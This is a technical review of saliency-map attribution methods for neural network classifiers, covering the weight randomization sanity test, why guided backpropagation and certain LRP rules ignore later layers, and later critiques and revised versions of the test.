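The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform part of the image, all nine units have the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, some units can switch on or off, which changes the gradient.

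A single row of pixels shows the effect. Take a filter with weights $(2, -3, 2)$ and a row that goes from dark (0.1) to brighter (0.5) and continues unchanged on both sides:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit active | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
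| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the unit at the first bright pixel is off, which changes the gradient at that pixel and its two neighbours. Everywhere else, in both the dark and bright parts, the gradient is 1, the sum of the weights. The gradient therefore shows the edge but not the brightness. Multiplying the gradient by the input adds the brightness back, so the map shows the picture as well as its edges.

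This example doesn't depend on training. A different filter would give different numbers, but they would usually change in the same places. An exception is a filter whose weights all have the same sign. On an image without negative values, it switches every unit on or every unit off, so its gradient shows no edges. The chance that nine random weights all have the same sign is 1 in 256.

The analysis doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails the weight test and the gradient passes. In this network the signal reaching every ReLU from above is 1, so guided backpropagation has no negative signal to discard, and both methods give the same scores. They differ only in deeper networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar to the edge effect may occur when convolutional layers are stacked, but they do not derive it.

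Among Inception v3's saliency maps for three photographs (a junco, some corn and a wheaten terrier), those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to an edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM. When everything except the edges in a photograph was set to zero, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked similar to those of the original.

A correct attribution map can resemble the output of an edge detector. Image classifiers use edges, as two reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues noted, and a one-layer convolutional network with pooling is practically an edge detector, so a correct explanation of it should show edges. The resemblance mainly explains why people find the maps convincing. Edges outline the object that a person would consider important, even if the network cannot recognize it. The randomization tests are stronger evidence than the resemblance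 because they change the network and keep the photograph the same.

### The dispute over Integrated Gradients

Earlier in 2018, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made a broader claim. It reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation, and its examples included Integrated Gradients. Even the plain gradient did not clearly pass, because its correlation fell at first and then stayed steady as more of Inception v3 was randomized.

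Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who had introduced Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note About* (2018) that the result came from how the workshop paper compared the maps. They discussed only Integrated Gradients on MNIST and made two objections.

Sundararajan and Taly first objected that the workshop paper took absolute values before computing the rank correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. In the signed maps, parts of a handwritten 8 also changed from positive to negative, and whole strokes broke into disconnected pieces.

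The second objection concerned black pixels. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in every network, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation even if the remaining scores have nothing in common. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation in a large image is

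$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1 - z)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 percent are zero, so the workshop paper's correlation of nearly 1 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST was almost guaranteed.

Sundararajan and Taly then excluded the black pixels but still took absolute values. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, and levelled off at about 0.4. To explain why it didn't fall further, they multiplied digits by random vectors and compared the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining similarity was therefore about what the shared input produces on its own, and it is close to the 0.45 calculated for evenly spread pixel values.

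They also noted that their own signed maps hide the overall size of the scores, because each map is scaled to the same range of brightness. The sum of the scores, which by completeness equals the change in the logit from the baseline, approached zero as the network became random. This fall is weaker evidence than the change in signs, because it depends on how large the random weights are. The small networks' new weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes the logits small. Larger random weights could have kept the sum high.

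The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues followed later that year and took up several of these points. It reports rank correlations with and without signs, shows signed maps next to absolute-value ones, and adds SSIM and histograms of gradients for photographs, where black pixels are less of a problem than in MNIST. According to one reviewer's summary, the submitted version still grouped Integrated Gradients with guided backpropagation as methods that produce very similar maps for trained and random networks. The published version, however, lists only guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as failing, and describes Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as cases where visual inspection and the signed rank correlation give different results.

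Adebayo and colleagues accept that scaling hides properties such as the sum of the scores, but maintain that this does not change how people perceive the maps. Someone shown an Integrated Gradients map from a network trained on random labels could still mistake it for a legitimate explanation, because the digit is clearly visible.

The objections refute the claim that Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on the weights, but they don't show that people can see this dependence in an ordinary absolute-value map. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, and agreed that careless visualization can lose information contained in the scores. Their results suggest that a better version of the test for methods that multiply by the input would keep the signs, leave out pixels that equal the baseline, and compare the correlation with the one obtained when the same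 image is multiplied by random vectors.

In a user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, participants firmly rejected a classifier with a random top layer because its predicted labels were wrong. They rarely gave the attribution maps as the reason.

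## Why guided backpropagation and related rules ignore later layers

All of a classifier's logits share the same hidden layers and differ only in the weights of the output layer. A method whose maps don't depend on those weights therefore gives the same map for every class. Comparing guided backpropagation's maps for two classes on the same image is thus a second way to check its failure in the weight randomization test, without changing the trained network.

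Kavak and Wachinger compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen other class, using SSIM, where 1 means that the maps are identical:

| Method | Similarity across classes |
|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.9999 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.860 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.562 |
| Gradient, signed | 0.484 |

The comparison is not exact, because the first three rows cover only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, while the gradient rows also include a vision transformer, but the gap is probably too large for this difference to explain. The three least class-sensitive methods still placed their highest-scoring pixel on the object in 78 to 91 percent of images, compared with 67 or 68 percent for the gradient. When a photograph has one main object, a map can highlight it without depending on the class.

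Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found the same contrast in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* when they compared maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps.

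### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain this with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, and all its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Each filter $w^{(i)}$ slides over small patches of the image. For a patch $y$, guided backpropagation adds up the filters like this:

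$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_i)\, a_i\, w^{(i)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight from the filter's unit to the chosen logit, and $a_i$ is 1 if the unit is active ($w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0$) and 0 otherwise. Taking $\max(0, v_i)$ discards negative signals.

With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the expected value of one term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so that expected value is the average of $\max(0, v_i)$ times the average of $a_i w^{(i)}$. The first average is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive and the same for every class.

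To find the second average, split each filter into a part along the patch and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on whether the unit is active, and it is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is always positive for an active unit, so it can't cancel. This leaves

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

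which is a copy of the patch, rescaled to a fixed length. Adding up the overlapping patches gives the whole image, provided that all patches had about the same length to begin with. If they didn't, the rescaling brightens the dim patches, and the map shows the photograph with its local brightness evened out. Choosing another class changes the individual $v_i$ but not their average, so the map stays the same.

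The same calculation explains why this network's gradient looks like noise. The gradient has no $\max$, so the output weights average to zero, and the positive and negative copies of the patch cancel. Deconvolution keeps the $\max$ but drops $a_i$, so it averages over all filters, active or not, and that average is also zero.

Deconvolution nevertheless redraws the image in networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The largest value usually comes from an active unit, so pooling blocks the backward signal to most inactive units, roughly as $a_i$ does in guided backpropagation. Pooling also blocks the signal to some active units, which Nie and colleagues suggest causes the odd textures in deconvolution maps.

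The number of filters needed grows with their size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error in the average below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the entire image as input, so far more units are needed. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

### From random to trained networks

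For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give a less rigorous argument. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so plain background activates few units and drops out of the map. The rest of the image reaches the first dense (fully connected) layer. In VGG-16, two randomly chosen units in that layer had nearly identical weight histograms, and they infer that both units would produce nearly the same map. This is weak evidence, because a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input. If the inference is right, the layers above only add up near-copies of one map, so the choice of class can't change the result much.

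Nie and colleagues tested more directly whether guided backpropagation ignores later layers. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map showed less of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, the map looked almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random.

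### Products of non-negative matrices

The failure extends well beyond guided backpropagation, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed. Many modified backpropagation rules multiply the relevance arriving at each layer by a matrix. One of these is the $z^+$-rule, a form of LRP that two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, also use. It divides the relevance of unit $j$ among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

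$$Z_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{kj} h_k)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1 because the unit passes on all its relevance. The final map is the product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$ applied to the relevance at the output, with $Z_1$ nearest the image.

Take a network with two pixels, two units in every layer and these four matrices:

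$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \quad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \quad Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \quad Z_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of the product is the map when all the relevance starts at the first top unit, and the second column is the map when it all starts at the second. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps point in the same direction.

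| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.84 |
| $Z_1 Z_2$ | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.97 |
| $Z_1 Z_2 Z_3$ | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.993 |
| $Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 Z_4$ | (0.526, 0.474) | (0.514, 0.486) | 0.9997 |

After one layer, the two units give different pixels the higher score. After four, both give the first pixel the higher score, and their scores are almost the same. This happens because each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a weighted average of the columns of $Z_1$, so it lies between them, and every further matrix narrows the range again. Any layers above these four can only determine where the map lies between the last two columns and multiply it by the total relevance.

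Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an endless sequence of non-negative matrices, of limited size, that settles down to a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, and applying it to any relevance vector $v$ gives

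$$c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c$$

The later layers affect only the number $\gamma \cdot v$, which sets the scale and sign of the map. Randomizing VGG-16's last layer sometimes turned a $z^+$ map into its negative.

A real network has a finite number of layers, and the theorem alone doesn't show how close its matrix product comes to rank one. So Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices based on VGG-16's layer sizes. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product aligned exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

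In convolutional layers, a 1 by 1 filter mixes channels within each location but not across locations, so the columns align separately at each location. Larger filters overlap, so they gradually align the columns across the whole map.

### Measuring the convergence

To measure this in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a high layer with two different random vectors, pass both down using the method's own rule, and compute the cosine similarity between the results at each layer below. A similarity of 1 means that the direction of the relevance no longer depends on which of the two vectors it started from.

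The experiment used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It used 200 validation images, with five random vectors for each image.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | does not converge |
| LRP, $\epsilon$-rule without the stabilizing term | does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | does not converge |
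| $z^+$-rule (LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | converges, among the fastest |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | converges |
| LRP with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet | converges, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | converges more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | converge |

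Here "converges" means a similarity of at least 0.99. The $z^+$-rule converged even in the small six-layer network, where its median similarity was above 0.999999.

The other tests split the methods into the same two groups. When Sixt and colleagues explained a random class instead of the correct one, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 split them the same way. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random.

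PatternNet converges for a different reason. It computes each unit's pattern by multiplying the unit's weights by the covariance of its inputs, which pulls every pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Different units therefore have similar patterns even before the layers are combined. Sixt and colleagues note that this may be desirable, because PatternNet is supposed to recover a single signal. They could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, and their evidence that it does comes from one set of patterns.

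### Why DeepLIFT and the gradient escape

The gradient is also a product of matrices, but their entries include both positive and negative numbers, so the columns of the product don't have to become parallel. For example, the matrix with columns $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it. Any product of copies of this matrix also has perpendicular columns.

Negative entries make it possible to avoid convergence but don't guarantee it. In a network with only positive weights, the gradient would be a product of non-negative matrices and could converge too. Sixt and colleagues found no convergence in their trained networks, which have both positive and negative weights. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average true gradients, so they avoid convergence too. The theorem doesn't apply to VarGrad either, although VarGrad maps may still stay similar because they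 have no signs to change.

DeepLIFT shows most clearly what makes the difference. In the form that Sixt and colleagues analysed, it keeps positive and negative relevance in separate lists but lets them feed into each other. For units whose value is above the baseline, the positive relevance is

$$R^+_{l} = (W^+)^T R^+_{l+1} + (W^-)^T R^-_{l+1}$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, so evidence against a class in a later layer can still change which pixels score highly.

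Sixt and colleagues then removed the exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. This leaves two separate chains of matrices. The matrices in the first chain are non-negative. Those in the second have no positive entries, but the product of any two of them is non-negative. The theory predicts that both chains converge, and the altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge. A method that tracks negative relevance therefore also has to mix it with positive relevance to avoid the problem.

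### Alignment with the input

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or RectGrad. RectGrad keeps a signal only where the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Both methods use positive and negative weights, and what they delete depends on the signal, so no fixed matrix can describe their effect at a layer. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give one explanation for these methods and the $z^+$-rule in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

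All three delete terms from ordinary backpropagation. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, RectGrad removes signals below its threshold, and the $z^+$-rule removes negative weights (apart from a rescaling and a final multiplication by the input). In each case, the deletion increases the inner product between the signal and the activations $h$ of the layer below:

$$\langle h,\ \text{filtered signal} \rangle > \langle h,\ \text{ordinary signal} \rangle$$

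The signal therefore tends to resemble the activations more closely, and at the bottom of the network the "activations" are the image.

Zheng and colleagues first extend the image-recovery result to every rule of this type. The random weights no longer have to be Gaussian, only equally likely to point in any direction. Their second theorem deals with depth, where Nie and colleagues had argued that the signal reaching the first hidden layer of a deep random network is still random with mean zero. Zheng and colleagues object that once a higher layer has aligned the signal with its activations, the two are no longer independent.

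They show that this dependence helps the reconstruction. If a layer's weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, a signal proportional to the activations produces a map closer to the input than independent random numbers do. Alignment with the activations in one layer therefore improves alignment in the layer below. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so randomizing the top layers doesn't stop this.

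In VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced ordinary backpropagation with each of the three rules, one layer at a time from the top. The similarity between map and image tended to rise with each replacement. This similarity was higher in a random network than in the trained one, whose weight vectors are less perpendicular and vary more in length. They also started the backward pass from only the most active or only the least active units of a layer. For the higher layers, both choices produced nearly the same map.

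Another experiment deleted weights in the top layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a dense layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers would affect the maps. But convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so deleting most connections could blank out whole regions of the map under either explanation. The experiment does show that some changes to the top layers can alter these maps, even though randomizing the weights there leaves them almost the same.

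Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, not how important each pixel is. This fits the way background, which fails to activate a trained network's higher units, disappears from the maps. But the maps still cannot separate evidence for "cat" from evidence for "dog" when both animals are in the photograph.

### Which forms of LRP pass

Not all LRP rules fail. The $\epsilon$-rule does not converge because, in a ReLU network, it is practically the same as gradient times input.

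That depends on the network having negative weights. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that have only non-negative weights, and apply the $\epsilon$-rule there. They call the method SplitLRP. When the activations are non-negative too, the $\epsilon$-rule and the $z^+$-rule are the same apart from the stabilizing term. Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after on 566 images:

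| Method | Histograms of gradients | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.35 |

By the first two measures, SplitLRP and deconvolution barely react to the random layers. By SSIM, however, DeepLIFT is the least affected, while the gradient is still the most affected. Unlike the rank correlation, SSIM depends on the size of the scores, and a rank-one product still allows their scale to change. Zimmermann and Loho blame exploding gradients caused by the non-negative weights. But LRP keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the rank-one theorem seems the simpler explanation.

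The $\epsilon$-rule's maps are noisy, which is one reason for using the $\alpha\beta$-rules instead. These weight positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_l = (\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-)\, R_{l+1}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Raising $\beta$ lets more negative relevance through. According to Sixt and colleagues, the most common setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, still converges. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence on VGG-16 is weaker, but the maps become noisy again.

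Some of LRP's developers, including Binder and Samek, have recommended using the $\epsilon$-rule in the dense layers and an $\alpha\beta$-rule in the convolutional ones (*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, 2019). Sixt and colleagues found that this partly helps on VGG-16. The maps change when the weights are random, but mainly because whole regions become brighter or dimmer. The dense layers can affect how much relevance each region gets, but not which details stand out within it. The relevance of each region may be enough to show roughly where an object is.

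On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. The network has only one dense layer, and the backward pass then goes through an averaging step that sends the same signal to every location. The last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix the whole grid.

Another LRP rule, the $\gamma$-rule, adds $\gamma$ times the positive part of each weight to the weight itself. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the $\epsilon$-rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the $z^+$-rule. At moderate values of $\gamma$, some negative entries remain, so the theorem doesn't apply. The $\gamma$-rule may still fail, as the rule with $\alpha = 2$ does despite having negative entries. Zimmermann and Loho compared SplitLRP with the $\gamma$-rule on other measures but did not include the $\gamma$-rule in their randomization test.

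Contrastive versions of these methods subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen one. In the two-pixel example, subtracting one final column from the other leaves $(0.012, -0.012)$. The classes now have different maps, but four layers have shrunk the difference from 1 to 0.012, and more layers would shrink it further.

For some uses, a map that ignores the later layers may be good enough. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the image contains no evidence for another class.

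## Whether the weight randomization test measures what it should

The mathematics of modified backpropagation independently explains why guided backpropagation ignores later layers, but most of the weight randomization test's other conclusions are based on the test alone. The test classifies a method as ignoring the weights if its map stays the same when they are randomized, and as tracking them if the map changes. However, the map can also stay the same because the trained and random networks respond to the same pixels, or change because both maps are mostly noise.

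### When any network would highlight the same pixels

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start with MNIST. Because each picture contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a network of the same design with random weights may respond to it too. The two maps can then agree even if the method is perfect. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

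Yona and Greenfeld express this as a causal diagram. The task $T$ determines both the images $X$ in the test and what the trained model learns, and the map depends on the image and the model. They conclude that the task is a confounder, a common cause that can distort an apparent effect. Their remedy is to average the difference between the trained and random maps over all the tasks that an image $x$ could belong to:

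$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random model. The original test used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Strictly speaking, the diagram does not show confounding, because the test gives both networks the same image, which blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. The argument still shows that training can change the map a little for one task and a lot for another. A small change on one task therefore doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the weights.

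To find tasks with larger changes, Yona and Greenfeld altered the data in three ways:

- They deleted the bottom half of every second digit on average and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a whole digit, the guided backpropagation map of this network clearly differed from that of a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99 percent accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.
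- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy, and both methods marked only the relevant photograph. For a random network, and for the same network before fine-tuning, they marked both.

The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the differences between the maps are large. They refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on what a network has learned. They don't show that the maps depend on the later layers, because none of the experiments randomized only those layers. Guided backpropagation depends on early filters, and a network trained to detect rectangles probably learns different early filters from one trained to classify digits, so those filters alone could explain the differences.

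### Photographs and sentences

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by $x - x'$. On an Inception network with random weights, removing the multiplication cut the SSIM by about half. It also changed the maps from other methods, including DeepLIFT. This supports the earlier calculation with random vectors, in which the shared input alone made two maps similar.

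They then tested BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, so they summed the scores over the list to get one score per word. After randomization, the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. Positive and negative scores within a word tend to cancel in the sum, and the numbers in the list form no visible pattern like the outline of a bird.

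Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that randomizing a model's weights changes attributions more for text than for images. But they used SSIM to compare attributions for images and cosine similarity for text. With signed rank correlation, the median similarity fell to about zero for both, so at least part of the difference comes from the choice of measure.

Their results also suggest that randomization can make an attribution method less accurate. On Inception, the infidelity of Integrated Gradients (an error score related to completeness) rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 12 million when randomization had reached the middle layers. They attribute this to rougher gradients, which make a sum over steps a poor approximation of the integral. Some of the change in a map may therefore be numerical error. Larger outputs could also raise infidelity, because it is a squared error.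 On BERT, infidelity stayed close to zero throughout.

### Why noise gets the best scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They first argue that the similarity measures favor random noise. Unrelated windows have zero covariance, which shrinks the factor of SSIM that compares patterns to $C_2 / (\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)$. With a variance of 0.05 in each window and the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, this factor is about 0.009. Windows with the same means and variances can score lower only if their covariance is negative. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get the best possible result. They prove the same for rank correlation and the mean squared difference.

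Noise in a method's maps also improves its result on the test. If the informative parts of the maps from the trained and randomized networks have a correlation of 0.8, and unrelated noise makes up half the variance of each map, the correlation between the whole maps is only 0.4. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, a phenomenon known as gradient shattering, so gradient-based methods may do better on the test than they should.

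Binder and colleagues see a possible sign of this in the mean squared difference. They scaled every map to a mean square of 1, so two unrelated maps with an average score of zero have a difference of 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. However, a noise-free signed map would also average 2 if its scores were weighted sums over the last hidden layer, because random output weights are as likely to reverse such a map as to preserve it. A value near 2 could therefore come from either noise or real dependence on the weights.

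Whether gradient noise is an error is also debatable. If the network's slope really changes sharply from one input to the next, a gradient map that changes with it correctly measures sensitivity.

### What random top layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its shape when only the upper layers are random. The network is then $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ doesn't either, whatever $g$ is, so a method with the dummy property must give that pixel zero both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, LRP still gave little relevance to skin, grass and the surface of a lake in each of five random draws.

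Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Take a unit with random Gaussian weights and split its inputs into $n_L$ large and $n_S$ small activations, where every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. Each group's total contribution is a Gaussian random number with mean zero, and the large group's total usually has the wider spread. If the large group's total is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

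$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this probability is about 3 percent. With ten times as many small activations, it rises to only about 10 percent. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them to be low.

If two inputs connect only to the same unit and one contributes more to it, gradient times input, Shapley values and LRP score that input at least as high as the other. Regions with strong activations should therefore stay prominent in the attribution maps regardless of the upper layers' weights.

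The proof behind this argument covers only a single unit. It concerns the size of contributions more than their sign, so it mainly predicts that absolute-value maps will stay similar. The argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the derivative of an active unit with respect to an input is the weight, regardless of the input's size. It also predicts only partial similarity, so it can't explain the rank correlation of about 1.00 that Zimmermann and Loho found for SplitLRP after randomizing three layers.

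Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and add it back to the output, also cause a problem when one layer is randomized at a time. A network with skip connections is approximately a sum $A(x) + B(x)$, where only $A$ depends on the random weights. By linearity, the attribution for $B$ stays the same. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A large change in the map would have been wrong here, so Sarpong and Commey go too far in writing that an attribution that does not change substantially "is not explaining the model".

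### Why occlusion gives a different ranking

Conflicting results from two tests prompted these arguments. Binder and colleagues compared attribution methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In an occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how fast the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the weight randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

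Five of the paper's six authors had helped to introduce LRP, which does well in the occlusion ranking, but the disagreement is real. The occlusion ranking may still be wrong. Blurred patches create unusual images, and the results depend on how the experimenter replaces the pixels, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Most ImageNet photographs also have one main object, and blurring it lowers the probability of the correct class, so a map can do well by marking the object without regard to the class.

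Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight randomization test should be used only to check whether randomizing the weights affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest refining the test by comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to and by leaving out what passes through skip connections. Both refinements are hard to define for networks in general.

### Two repaired versions of the test

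In response to these criticisms, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smooth version reduces gradient noise by averaging each attribution over noisy copies of the image, for both the trained and the random network, before computing the SSIM between the two averaged maps. They recommend 50 copies because using more changed little.

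On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing made the maps of gradient-based methods more similar before and after randomization, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. It hardly affected guided backpropagation or the $z^+$-rule. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for only about a tenth of the difference. SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, so the smooth version of the test evaluates a SmoothGrad version of each method instead of the method people use.

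The other repair, which Hedström and colleagues call the efficient version, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins, computes the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and measures the map's complexity by its entropy:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}}) - \xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

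The entropy is 0.33 if 90 percent of a map's scores fall into one bin and 10 percent into another, and 1.39 if the scores spread evenly over four bins. The idea is that a fully random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be more complex than the trained network's and $q$ should be positive. A map of pure noise is about equally complex before and after randomization, so it gets a $q$ near zero instead of the best score.

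Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP with the $\epsilon$-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked slightly below them. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result.

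This reversal does not show that guided backpropagation depends on the later layers, because the efficient version randomizes the whole network, including the early filters. Guided backpropagation leaves out much of the background in a trained network but reproduces the whole image in a random one, which alone could raise the entropy. The gradient map is already noisy in the trained network, so its entropy can rise less. Entropy also does not depend on where the scores are, so shuffling a map's pixels would not change the result.

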